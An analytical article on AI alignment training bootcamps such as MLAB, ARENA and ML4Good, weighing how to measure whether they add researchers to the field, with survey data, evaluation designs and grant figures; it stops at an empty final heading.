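# The debate over AI alignment bootcamps and the shortage of researchers

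## What the bootcamps are and what is in dispute

AI alignment bootcamps are full-time machine learning courses, about one to six weeks long, for people who want to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Participants spend most of their time writing code. They build a small language model from its parts, train it, and then examine how it works. The first bootcamp ran in Berkeley, California, in January 2022. Organisers hope the courses bring capable people into a small field, and bring them in sooner. People in the field disagree about how far this happens, and much of the disagreement is about what graduates would have done without the courses.

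Bootcamps fall between two other kinds of training, introductory reading courses and mentored fellowships. In an introductory course, such as the eight-week curriculum that the researcher Richard Ngo compiled, participants work through readings and finish with a project. Ngo's curriculum does not aim to teach programming or machine learning, and he points people who want those skills to other courses. In a mentored fellowship, participants spend several months doing research under an experienced researcher. MATS is the fellowship that comes up most often in this debate. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda offered about eight people a paid twelve-week research phase, with an hour and a half of supervision a week for each pair as they wrote a paper. A bootcamp has exercises and teaching assistants instead of that supervision, and any research project usually takes up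 the last week or so.

### MLAB and REMIX

Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure announced the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) as three weeks of teaching for about 20 people, with an optional fourth week for projects. Redwood is an alignment research non-profit, and Lightcone runs the online forum LessWrong. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, and the format draws heavily on such schools.

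In the end 28 people came. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* describes what they did. In the first week they learned PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and rebuilt some of it themselves, including the procedure that lets a network learn from its errors. In the second week they wrote two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, from scratch. The third week covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ways of spreading a large training run over many machines. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day and also had lectures and reading. Redwood wanted strong programmers with roughly a year of university applied mathematics, and expected about half of the second cohort to be students and half professionals.

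Shlegeris chose small implementation exercises over reading papers or replicating whole ones because learners find out much faster whether something small works. Some participants were surprised by how little alignment the course contained. He replied that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge later. That is a reasonable view of how to teach, but people who learn these skills can also use them in jobs that have nothing to do with alignment, so the course's value to alignment depends heavily on whom the organisers admit.

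Redwood Research planned about 40 places for the second MLAB, in August 2022. It has not run a third and lists no plans for one. It turned instead to REMIX, a month-long programme that it first ran in the winter of 2022–23. REMIX focused on mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

REMIX is a borderline case of a bootcamp. Redwood Research called it "a research sprint rather than a purely educational program" and planned to take 30 to 50 paid participants. The first week followed MLAB's pattern of pair programming and set exercises. Participants then worked in small groups, where they picked something a small language model does, guessed at the mechanism, and tested the guess with a method Redwood had devised. The method could reject an explanation but never confirm one. Shlegeris thought the research alone would probably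 repay the money spent, though he saw strong reasons to doubt this. He wrote that the decision rested partly on capacity building, the funders' term for increasing the number and ability of people working on a problem.

### ARENA and ML4Good

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the closest thing MLAB has to a successor. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, traces its curriculum to MLAB, a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, and feedback from ARENA's first run. The second run lasted six weeks. Participants spent eight days on transformers (the design behind current language models) and mechanistic interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on training at scale, and then did their own projects.

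The eighth run took place in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026 and was a week shorter. ARENA planned an optional week on neural network basics; a week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do); and a final week for replicating or extending a research paper. Applicants needed good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA paid no stipend but covered travel, housing and food.

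ARENA received 571 applications for that run, and 26 people finished it. Twelve of them held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so people don't always follow the usual order of reading course, bootcamp and fellowship. The organisers say ARENA is not a true entry-level programme. They select first for how likely an applicant is to go into AI safety rather than general AI development, because the skills they teach are useful in both. They then select for technical aptitude.

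ML4Good, by contrast, has moved towards shorter and more numerous courses. It began in France in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, a non-profit that tries to direct scientific research at large global problems. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet describe the original format in *Introducing EffiSciences’ AI Safety Unit*. Two teachers taught 16 to 20 trainees for ten days in a rented country lodge, at a cost of about €900 a head. The trainees spent about seven hours a day on material drawn from MLAB and their evenings on the case for AI risk. The organisers deliberately made the camp much shorter than MLAB because they had concluded that most of the benefit came from getting people started in the field, and comparatively little from the machine learning they picked up.

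ML4Good has since shortened its camps to eight days and expanded to more countries. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever Governance Bootcamp* lists courses in Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy, and ML4Good added Canada and South Africa in spring 2026. Each camp takes about 20 people, who do 10 to 20 hours of preparation. Since July 2025, ML4Good has run a governance track alongside the technical one, for people headed into policy, strategy or communications. ML4Good (2026) asks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a reading course, and want to move on to a job, fellowship or project.

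Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a typical round drew 130 to 150 applications. She said interviewers cared more about a candidate's motivation and plans than about technical background, and that the organisation had begun to recruit working professionals alongside students because professionals are easier to place. She called ARENA "extremely technical". The two courses share exercises, but ARENA mostly emphasises skill, while ML4Good mostly emphasises commitment.

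### From a course to a researcher

These courses add to alignment research only if five things happen in turn. The organisers select someone able, the course teaches that person something useful, and it changes or speeds up their career. The person then does work that nobody else would have done as well, and that work matters. A course could do the first three very well and still add almost nothing if equally good candidates were available for the jobs its graduates took.

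ARENA's organisers judge each run by whether they found good participants, taught them, connected them with the AI safety community and helped them move into it sooner. These criteria follow participants only as far as starting a career. The later effects are hard to see from inside a course, because they depend on who else applied for the job and how the research turned out years later.

Selection also makes the bootcamps' effect hard to judge. About one person finished ARENA's 2026 course for every 22 applications, and ML4Good accepts roughly one applicant in seven. People chosen that carefully would tend to do well even without the course, so their later success is weak evidence that the teaching worked.

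The ideal measure of a bootcamp is its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is hard to determine. Suppose Ines, a software engineer, attends a bootcamp in spring and by autumn is a research engineer at an AI safety organisation. The bootcamp can truthfully report a placement, but the placement does not show whether she would have got the job anyway.

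But suppose Ines had already decided to switch. Without the bootcamp, she would have worked through the exercises at home and started the same job on the same day. In that case, the bootcamp did not add a researcher to the field.

Now suppose that the bootcamp did change Ines's mind, and that she would otherwise have stayed in her old job for good. But the organisation that hired her had a second-choice candidate who was just as good and would have said yes. This is called displacement, which means that a graduate takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. If the other candidate gives up on the field, the number of researchers is again unchanged.

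So the placement adds a researcher only if Ines would not otherwise have entered and the job would not otherwise have been filled equally well. Both conditions have to hold, and between them they can shrink a number quickly. Say ten graduates of a course take jobs in the field. Six would have got there regardless, and equally good candidates would have taken two of the remaining four jobs. The organisers count ten placements, and the field has gained two researchers. (These figures are made up, and a real course might do much better or much worse.)

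If a bootcamp graduate takes a job that the second-choice candidate would have done somewhat worse, the gain is the difference between the two. If the second-choice candidate then takes another alignment job that would have stayed empty, the field still gains a person, though not the one counted in the alumni statistics. Displacement therefore matters most where good applicants outnumber jobs, and hardly at all where employers leave jobs open because they can't find anyone suitable.

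When organisers use the word "counterfactual", they usually leave out displacement, the possibility that a participant takes a job an equally good candidate would have filled. Dana and colleagues estimated that two French camps with 36 participants had produced 7.4 "counterfactual full-time equivalents", their own guess at how much AI safety work the participants would do in the coming months because of the camps. The estimate tries to allow for what participants would have done anyway, but not for displacement. Their broader tally of highly engaged people included some who were studying, writing blog posts or running courses, as well as researchers. ARENA's organisers described two participants from the 2026 run as "counterfactual placements" because their hiring processes had begun through attending the course. Neither process had finished, and the description does not rule out an equally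 good rival for either job.

Helping someone reach the same job sooner is a separate benefit. Suppose Ines would have made the switch anyway, but a year later. The bootcamp then gives the field one extra year of her work, provided nobody as good would have held the post during that year. If she stays for five years after the date she would have arrived anyway, those five years are not due to the bootcamp. Adding a researcher can therefore be worth several times as much as hastening one, though the records count each as one placement.

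The year may still be worth a lot to someone who expects the decisive work on AI safety to fall within the next few years, because they will value research done now far above research done later. Oliveira said ML4Good turned towards professionals partly because its board thought the time left was getting shorter and wanted people who could contribute at once, without a string of fellowships first.

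### The positions

The organisers argue first that ordinary education leaves a gap. O'Rourke and McDougall call hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck" for people starting out in AI safety, and found that their participants had not encountered transformers in their undergraduate courses. Dana and colleagues think the gap is at least as much a lack of momentum, since able students often do not realise that they could be doing useful work within two years.

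Funders largely accept this and take a longer-term view. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant to ARENA as capacity building, which treats a course as an investment in the number and ability of people who will be available later.

People who ask for better measurement don't necessarily think that bootcamps fail. They argue that placements and satisfied participants are not evidence of what would have happened otherwise, and that organisers could find out more. For example, organisers could run a near-miss comparison, which follows applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out. The organisers concede some of this. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged that it was hard to measure their counterfactual impact, given the other programmes and the free material online.

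Other critics accept that bootcamps produce competent juniors but doubt that the field is short of juniors. They see a mentorship bottleneck, in which growth depends on how many senior people can supervise newcomers, and more graduates only lengthen the queue for supervision. EffiSciences ran into a similar problem early on. Dana and colleagues called the existing routes into research "clogged" because many of the students they had trained could not find a first internship.

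Last, some critics say that too many entrants choose mechanistic interpretability and that the courses encourage it. Shlegeris himself called the kind of work that REMIX did "streetlight interpretability", meaning that researchers had picked model behaviours because they looked easy to explain, though he still thought it worth doing. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that interpretability had taken up a very large fraction of ARENA's second run, and that new researchers liked it so much partly because programmes like theirs offered so much teaching material on it.

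## What participants report and what career tracking shows

Organisers mostly judge bootcamps by surveying participants, and ARENA publishes its results in detail. It held its seventh bootcamp in London in January and February 2026. Staff surveyed all 29 participants before the first day and again on the last day, with matching questions so that they could compare the answers.

### What ARENA's participants said

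ARENA's seventh run drew about 370 applications, compared with about 280 for the sixth and 330 for the fifth. It offered places to 34 applicants, nine of whom couldn't come, and added four people who had impressed the organisers in earlier rounds. Seven of the 29 participants were software engineers, seven had or were finishing doctorates, and three already worked as AI safety researchers.

Participants scored their own ability in each topic from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). They also guessed how many weeks they would have needed to reach the same level alone. Each topic took one week.

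| Topic | Score before | Score after | Weeks of self-study (guess) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network fundamentals (optional) | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 |

Participants surely learned something by spending a full-time week on a subject they barely knew, but how good they became is much less clear. They rated themselves, each deciding what a 7 meant, and after a week they had seen little of what an expert can do. Such ratings can't support ARENA's conclusion that the interpretability week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners" who could contribute to research.

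On the last day, the organisers asked participants how accurately they had rated their own knowledge five weeks earlier. Roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right, so a general tendency to underrate themselves at the start probably doesn't explain the gains. No one has checked the final scores. ARENA already sets applicants a coding test, and a second test at the end of the course would be better evidence than any of these ratings.

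Participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose only from 8.3 to 8.7. It had little room to rise because ARENA advertises mainly in AI safety channels and selects people who already seem likely to enter the field. So if the course adds researchers, it probably does so more by making people employable than by persuading them to work on AI safety. When asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, participants mentioned skills 14 times, personal connections 12 times, and confidence to take on the work 12 times.

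On the last day, four of the 29 were in hiring processes for technical AI safety jobs, one of them as a direct result of attending ARENA. Another 24 were applying for full-time jobs or planned to. Including the two "counterfactual placements" from the eighth run, participants or organisers attributed three unfinished hiring processes, among 55 people, to the course. That is a small number, but the last day of a course is far too early to count jobs.

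### How much time a bootcamp saves

ARENA's participants guessed that they would have needed about 9.4 weeks to learn alone what the course taught in four. Taken at face value, that saves 5.4 weeks per person, or about three person-years (157 weeks) across 29 people. Six people skipped the optional first week, which lowers the total slightly. A saving of that size on every run would be a real benefit even if ARENA never changed anyone's choice of career.

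But nobody in the group had tried the self-study, so their answers were guesses. They made them at the end of a course whose enjoyment they rated 9.7 out of 10, and may well have been generous to it. The error could also go the other way, because people often underestimate how long a project will take, and many who study alone give up. One participant wrote, "I don't think I would have succeeded remotely."

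Even an accurate guess would not measure how much alignment research the field gained. Someone heading for interpretability could have saved three weeks of self-study by skipping reinforcement learning. And if Ines, the engineer from the earlier example, is ready in April instead of June but her employer hires in September, the field gains nothing from the faster teaching. The staff's hours also have to be subtracted from the 157 weeks. The seventh run had two organisers, a head teaching assistant and five others who taught in rotation, among them Callum McDougall of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The figure of three person-years could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

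### Studies that followed careers

Looking up what participants did afterwards is more informative. Arb Research, a research consultancy, did this for AI Safety Camp, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact did it for its own 2022 alignment course. Neither programme is a bootcamp, so the results apply only loosely to ARENA or ML4Good. AI Safety Camp puts participants into teams to work on research projects, and BlueDot's course was introductory.

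Arb Research first surveyed past participants for its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned. Only 24 people replied, about a tenth of all past participants. People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to answer such surveys, so Arb Research also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It identified those who did more AI safety research after the camp than before, then judged whether each would have done so without the camp.

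They thought the most reasonable estimate was that the camp had turned 7.9% of participants into researchers, or eight out of 101. For future camps they expected 5–10%, at a cost of $12,000–30,000 for each new researcher. Under the most cautious assumption, that the camp had converted nobody who failed to reply to the survey, the share fell to 4 in 249, or 1.6%, and each new researcher would cost four or five times as much.

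Arb Research's method accounts for people who don't answer surveys, which makes it a big improvement on asking participants, but it still relies on someone's guess about what each person would otherwise have done. Arb noted that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of those who seemed to take a big step afterward may not have needed the camp to do so.

In *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, BlueDot Impact compared the CVs and career plans that 342 of its participants submitted in 2022 with what they were doing about two years later, using public profiles and a survey. It counted 18 people who were working on AI safety at the start and 123 who were doing so roughly full-time by 2024, an increase of 105.

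Of the 105, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claimed only to have helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. That is at most about 6% of the participants, close to Arb's estimate for a quite different programme.

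The agreement is encouraging, but it may be partly luck. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and made AI risk much more familiar, so some of the 20 might have moved into the field anyway. But wanting to work on AI safety doesn't guarantee doing so, and some of the 85 might never have managed it alone. The figure of 20 is therefore neither a firm minimum nor a firm maximum. Still, comparing 105 with 20 shows how far the number of alumni in the field can exceed the number whom even the organisers believe they added.

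Results from MATS, the mentored fellowship, look better, but they depend heavily on who responded. In MATS's 2024 survey of its first four cohorts, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. But only 72 people replied, 46% of the alumni. If none of the others were doing alignment research, the true share would be about 36%; if all of them were, it would be about 90%. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but the survey doesn't show where.

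In the same survey, 78% of those who had published said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines uncertain answers with fairly confident ones. Ten per cent of alumni thought the programme had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Thirty per cent would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

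In a later MATS survey, from 2025, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The difference between skills and CVs matters because better skills make someone a better researcher, while a stronger CV may only help them get a job over an equally good candidate. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

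Chris Clay's dataset of more than 600 people from nine fellowships can show where they went and how long they stayed. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay called the fellowships' counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and left it for others to work out. More alumni data alone would not be enough to measure that impact, because doing so also requires information about people who did not attend.

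### The missing comparison group

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 talent programmes, including ARENA, MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, had published about their results. None had published any comparison group, whether rejected applicants, similar people from elsewhere or a randomised control. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

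Surveys can reach more than half the alumni. The organisers of ML Safety Scholars, a summer course in 2022, got answers from every graduate by making the stipend depend on it. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes how students filled in an anonymous questionnaire, then confirmed on a separate named form that they had done so. This works well at the end of a course, but two years later organisers have no stipend to withhold and have to look people up.

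Thomas-Walters proposed near-miss comparisons, in which programmes compare the applicants they barely accepted with those they narrowly rejected. Every programme in her audit rejected a large majority of applicants and had numerical scores and contact details for them. If a bootcamp has 30 places, the applicants ranked 29th and 31st are probably about equally able and keen, but only the first attends. If the careers of many such pairs later diverge, the course is a likely cause.

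Some evidence suggests that rankings this close together mean little. In one exercise that Thomas-Walters cited, a senior researcher reviewed their own early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers and rated the same people again. The average barely changed, but individual ratings moved a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had at first rated one of the two strongest "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

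A regression discontinuity is a more careful version of the same comparison. It accounts for the tendency of higher-scoring applicants to do better whether or not they attend.

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any data. Thomas-Walters suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. Collect the application scores, and find the outcome for accepted and rejected applicants alike, mostly from public profiles.
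3. Fit one line relating score to outcome among the rejected applicants, and another among the accepted.
4. Extend both lines to the cutoff score and measure the gap between them.

If the line for rejected applicants reaches 30% at the cutoff and the line for accepted applicants starts at 45%, the estimated effect of an offer is 15 percentage points. The 30% is the share of people with that score who would be working on AI safety without the course. With outcome Y, score S and cutoff c, the effect is E[Y | S just above c] − E[Y | S just below c].

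The analyst should count everyone who received an offer, including those who didn't attend. Nine of the 34 people whom ARENA selected for its seventh run dropped out, and if some did so because they had found a job, excluding them would make the course look worse than it is. Dividing the effect of an offer by the share of people who attended gives the effect of attending. With 25 of 34 attending, a 15-point effect of an offer implies an effect of about 20 points for those who attended. The analyst should also protect applicants' privacy, since they gave their details for selection, not research.

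The main difficulty is small samples. If a simple study compared 30 people who attended a bootcamp with 30 who nearly did, and 40% of the near-misses ended up in AI safety, the bootcamp would have to raise that share to about 75% for the study to detect the effect reliably. This assumes the usual standards of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a rise to 60% would take about 95 people in each group, and detecting a rise to 50% would take nearly 400. A regression discontinuity would need still more, because people far from the cutoff contribute little to the estimate.

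A study of one cohort would therefore probably detect no effect, and a careless reader would conclude that the bootcamp had failed. Thomas-Walters recommended pooling data across programmes for this reason. ARENA could also pool data from three or four of its own runs, which would be enough for the simple comparison to detect a 20-point effect.

A much larger sample would still leave two problems. Many near-miss applicants will get into some other programme, so the study would measure how much better ARENA is than the alternatives. That helps a funder choose between courses, but it could make bootcamps as a whole look less useful than they are. Displacement makes them look more useful than they are. If an ARENA graduate beats a near-miss applicant to a job, this counts as one success and one failure, although the field has the same number of researchers either way. To measure displacement,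 someone has to ask employers who else they would have hired. Thomas-Walters found no programme in her audit that had published anything on this, and suggested asking hiring managers when they make an offer.

### The programmes' replies

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have been hired without it. That is a reasonable goal for a fellowship, and equally for a bootcamp. But speed is no harder to study than whether someone would have been hired anyway. As Thomas-Walters answered, researchers can compare how long accepted and rejected applicants take to reach a first job.

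Kidd also thought there was too little time. He expected artificial general intelligence within a few years and said that a fellowship's most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also worried that admitting slightly weaker fellows would waste scarce mentors' time. These are serious objections to another commenter's suggestion of choosing fellows by lottery. They apply much less to a study of past applicants, which would not change anyone's admission and could start with people for whom 18 months have already passed.

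He also said that better evidence may exist in private. According to him, the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has made several detailed internal studies of MATS, and its staff may understand AI safety well enough to judge the work better than an outside evaluator could. He agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable. The private studies may be good and may justify the funder's confidence, but other people can't check them and other programmes can't learn from them.

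A commenter who had worked with ML4Good raised perhaps the hardest objection, that a camp's value comes mostly from its best few participants. The commenter guessed that the top three often achieve more than the other twelve combined. A comparison around the cutoff would never include them. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without a course, so the camp may make a bigger difference to people near the cutoff.

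Both could be right about different people. A brilliant applicant who already has offers from AI safety organisations gains little from a bootcamp, while an equally brilliant one who had never considered the field might gain a great deal. Thomas-Walters accepted that her design would help decide whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but would be less useful for deciding whether a programme should exist. To decide that, organisers would have to look closely at how their best alumni entered the field, as Arb did with its 101.

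Some of the value may also go to employers. They know that anyone admitted to a competitive course has already been screened, which saves them work even if they would have hired the same person anyway. Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a real service and that programmes could measure it, at least crudely, by asking hiring managers what the search would otherwise have cost.

The audit did not cover ML4Good, but it prompted the organisation to publish an impact assessment it had written for a funding application. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, reported the response rate, and tried to estimate results for people who hadn't replied. It also published a full cost per outcome and the study's limitations. The study had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

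ML4Good would need to produce fairly few additional alignment researchers to justify its cost. Carolina Oliveira put the average cost of a camp at about €30,000, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. If one person per camp became an alignment researcher who otherwise would not have, the cost per additional researcher would be roughly the top of Arb's range for AI Safety Camp. But an effect of one in 20 is far too small for a near-miss comparison to detect in a single camp, or even in a full year of about twelve camps.

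## Why funders pay for bootcamps

Funders have paid for bootcamps for years without near-miss comparisons. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported ARENA since 2023 and has also supported ML4Good. Asya Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team, explained its reasoning in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Her team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. ARENA's grant that year was under 1% of the total, so Bergal is defending a much larger programme of spending than bootcamps alone.

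### The multiplier argument

If a researcher gives up a month of research and convinces an equally able friend to take up the same work for good, the field gains the friend's whole career. Bergal calls this the multiplier effect because it nearly doubles the researcher's lifetime contribution.

She says the argument needs one premise about the value of the direct work the recruiter gives up and another about how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. In a made-up example, someone with 30 working years left who spends one of them recruiting breaks even at about a 3% chance of gaining an equally able colleague for the other 29. If only five useful years remain, perhaps because AI systems will do the research after that, the chance must be 25% to break even, since the recruit would have only four years to contribute.

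Short timelines therefore weaken the argument. When a LessWrong reader raised this, someone replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, even some university students. This partly answers the objection, but a recruit who is useful after a year still has less time to justify the effort than one with decades ahead.

Bergal bases the first premise mostly on intuition, and says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. She thinks many recent hires at organisations such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. When she put this to Shlegeris, he did not know how many of them could, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wanted working researchers to give more of their time to capacity building.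 That would take less away from research than having them leave to run organisations, and it suits bootcamps, which can bring in a researcher to teach for a few days.

Bergal has more evidence for the second premise, though it applies less well to bootcamps. A university group may be the first place a student hears a serious case for AI risk, whereas ARENA selects people who are mostly persuaded already. ARENA may still change some minds. It reported that 18 of the 26 people in its eighth run felt their career goals had shifted at least partly, including four who felt they had shifted significantly.

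### The 2020 and 2023 surveys

Coefficient Giving surveyed people in or near the field in 2020 and again in 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants. The respondents included staff at AI companies, technical and policy organisations and capacity-building groups, along with promising people early in their careers. For one question, they listed the four most important influences on their current career path, with no suggested answers. In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

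| Influence | Respondents who named it (of 329) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MLAB or REMIX (part of the Redwood figure) | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

This is fairly good evidence that people who stayed in the field remember such programmes as important. Bergal warns that the sample may be skewed because her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought Coefficient's grantees to mind.

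Even a perfect sample of people in the field would leave out those who took a course and then worked on something else. People may also name an influence even if they would have entered the field without it. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, credited a career development grant and a governance fellowship with making him useful much faster, but thought he would probably have got into the field eventually. Someone like Hazell could reasonably list both among his top four influences even if neither had added a person to the field.

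MLAB and REMIX received only seven mentions, compared with 66 for 80,000 Hours, mostly because so few people had attended them. Anyone can read 80,000 Hours online, but the two bootcamps had only about 100 places between them. Seven is about 7% of those places, and Coefficient presumably didn't survey every former participant. REMIX had also only just finished. The count is therefore a poor measure of how well the courses worked for those who attended.

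Neither ARENA nor ML4Good appears in Bergal's published list of common survey answers, whose lowest entries had five mentions. Bergal says the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and ARENA was only getting started in 2023. Coefficient has therefore published almost no survey evidence about the two bootcamps it now supports most.

### Career histories

Bergal also asked people whose work she rates highly how they had come to do it. Max Nadeau's path included MLAB, though as a teacher. At a retreat, Tao Lin offered him a job as a teaching assistant and three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau had expected to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, where he got to know Ajeya Cotra, who had offered him a job by the time he graduated. He now makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient.

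Gabriel Wu took part in REMIX while at Harvard. It introduced him to Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations in Berkeley, and he then applied for a Redwood internship. He later directed Harvard's AI safety student group, worked with the Alignment Research Center, and joined OpenAI's alignment staff.

When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Nadeau began with the retreat and the people he had met at Harvard. Wu began with the students who had pressed him to apply for things, which he said made him much more likely to do REMIX. Neither man began with the bootcamp's teaching. The bootcamps seem to have helped by giving able students a reason to spend several weeks among people who might hire them. Bergal says she cherry-picked the stories to some extent, so they can show how a bootcamp might lead to a career but not how often one does.

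A funder could also count the same person several times. Wu passed through a student group, a workshop and REMIX before his first research job. If missing any one of them would have made him drop out, each could truthfully take credit for him. But together they would have added only one researcher, at the combined cost of all three.

A staff member at ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, gave similar testimony in a 2023 online comment. The commenter wrote that Redwood had been ARC Evals' biggest single source of hires, with three employees and two people on work trials. But the count covered MLAB, REMIX, former Redwood staff and people who had only applied to work at Redwood, so some of the five may never have attended a bootcamp. The commenter was also a friend of Redwood's staff, and ARC Evals had started out in Redwood's office space. Redwood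 was clearly good at gathering people worth hiring, but these hires don't show how much its courses taught them.

The strongest claim any of Bergal's interviewees made about a programme was about MATS, a mentored fellowship. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research agenda and find his first colleagues. He also credited personal grants, which left him with no financial excuse for putting off the work.

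### The grants

ARENA's funding grew quickly. Open Philanthropy gave it $18,800 in February 2023 and £100,000 later that year. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture*, a copy of the funder's records, lists another $223,569 to the AI company Conjecture for hosting the course. Open Philanthropy granted ARENA £245,895 in 2024. For 2025, it first recommended £817,200, then raised the figure to £845,790 in May.

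The stated purpose of the funding became more specific. In 2023 it was to help people interested in AI safety improve their technical skills. From 2024 it was to give talented people the skills, tools and surroundings they needed for "contributing directly to AI alignment in technical roles".

Other bootcamps received money on similar grounds. Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $284,629 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative for machine learning bootcamps in Berkeley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and for a student research programme at Harvard and MIT. It also funded ML4Good's camps, which were meant to help "early-career professionals" learn about machine learning and alignment. It gave €53,000 for one ten-day camp (*Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024*, 2024) and £82,300 for two in the UK.

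ML4Good itself then received £114,504 in January 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025). Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient's money, lists a later two-year grant of £709,496 that should last through 2026. ARENA thanked Coefficient again after its eighth run in summer 2026, so Coefficient's support for ARENA appears to have continued.

The grant descriptions are only a few sentences long. They don't set a target for the number of new researchers or estimate what participants would have done otherwise. Coefficient may well have made such estimates in private, as Kidd said it had for MATS. Thomas-Walters's audit urged funders to publish their evaluations.

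### What an added researcher might cost

ARENA's 2025 grant probably paid for its fifth, sixth and seventh runs, since ARENA described the seventh as part of its "2025 grant period" and compared it with the other two. The three runs had 28, 27 and 29 participants, or 84 in total, which would put the grant at about £10,100 per person.

The cost of an added researcher also depends on how often the two conditions from Ines's example are met. It equals £10,100 divided by the product of two shares: the share of participants who took jobs in the field and would not otherwise have entered it, and the share of those jobs that would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

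| Would not otherwise have entered | Job not otherwise filled as well | Researchers added (of 84) | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | 8.4 | £101,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.7 | £503,000 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2 | £5 million |

All these shares are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. Suppose employing a researcher costs £150,000 a year. In the first case, ARENA adds less than a year's salary to the cost of a whole career, which is a bargain if the research is any good. In the second, it adds more than three years' salary, so a funder would want the recruits to be unusually able or to stay a long time. In the third, the money would almost certainly do more good elsewhere.

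ARENA's reports give little evidence about which case is closest. Eight people left the fifth run with confirmed jobs in AI safety, but most had the offers before they arrived. By the last day of the sixth, one participant had found a part-time role through ARENA, and at least two were in hiring processes that came from it. One participant in the seventh was also in such a process. In total, at least four people out of 84, or about 5%, had a role or a hiring process through ARENA, though more may have followed once the others had time to apply.

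The calculation leaves out some benefits. ARENA puts its exercises online for free, and after the fifth run its organisers planned to shift effort towards people who study alone and other groups that teach the material. If those learners gain much, dividing the grant by 84 makes ARENA look more expensive than it is. The calculation also ignores the benefit of helping people start sooner. But it also omits the participants' own time and whatever other programmes spent on the same people.

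ML4Good costs much less per participant than ARENA. The German and UK grants come to roughly $55,000 a camp, or $2,750 for each of 20 participants, and Oliveira's average was lower still. ARENA spends about five to eight times as much per participant, so it has to produce five to eight times as many additional researchers per participant to match ML4Good's cost per researcher. It might, since its participants are closer to being employable, while many of ML4Good's will need more training at someone else's expense.

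### Harms and objections

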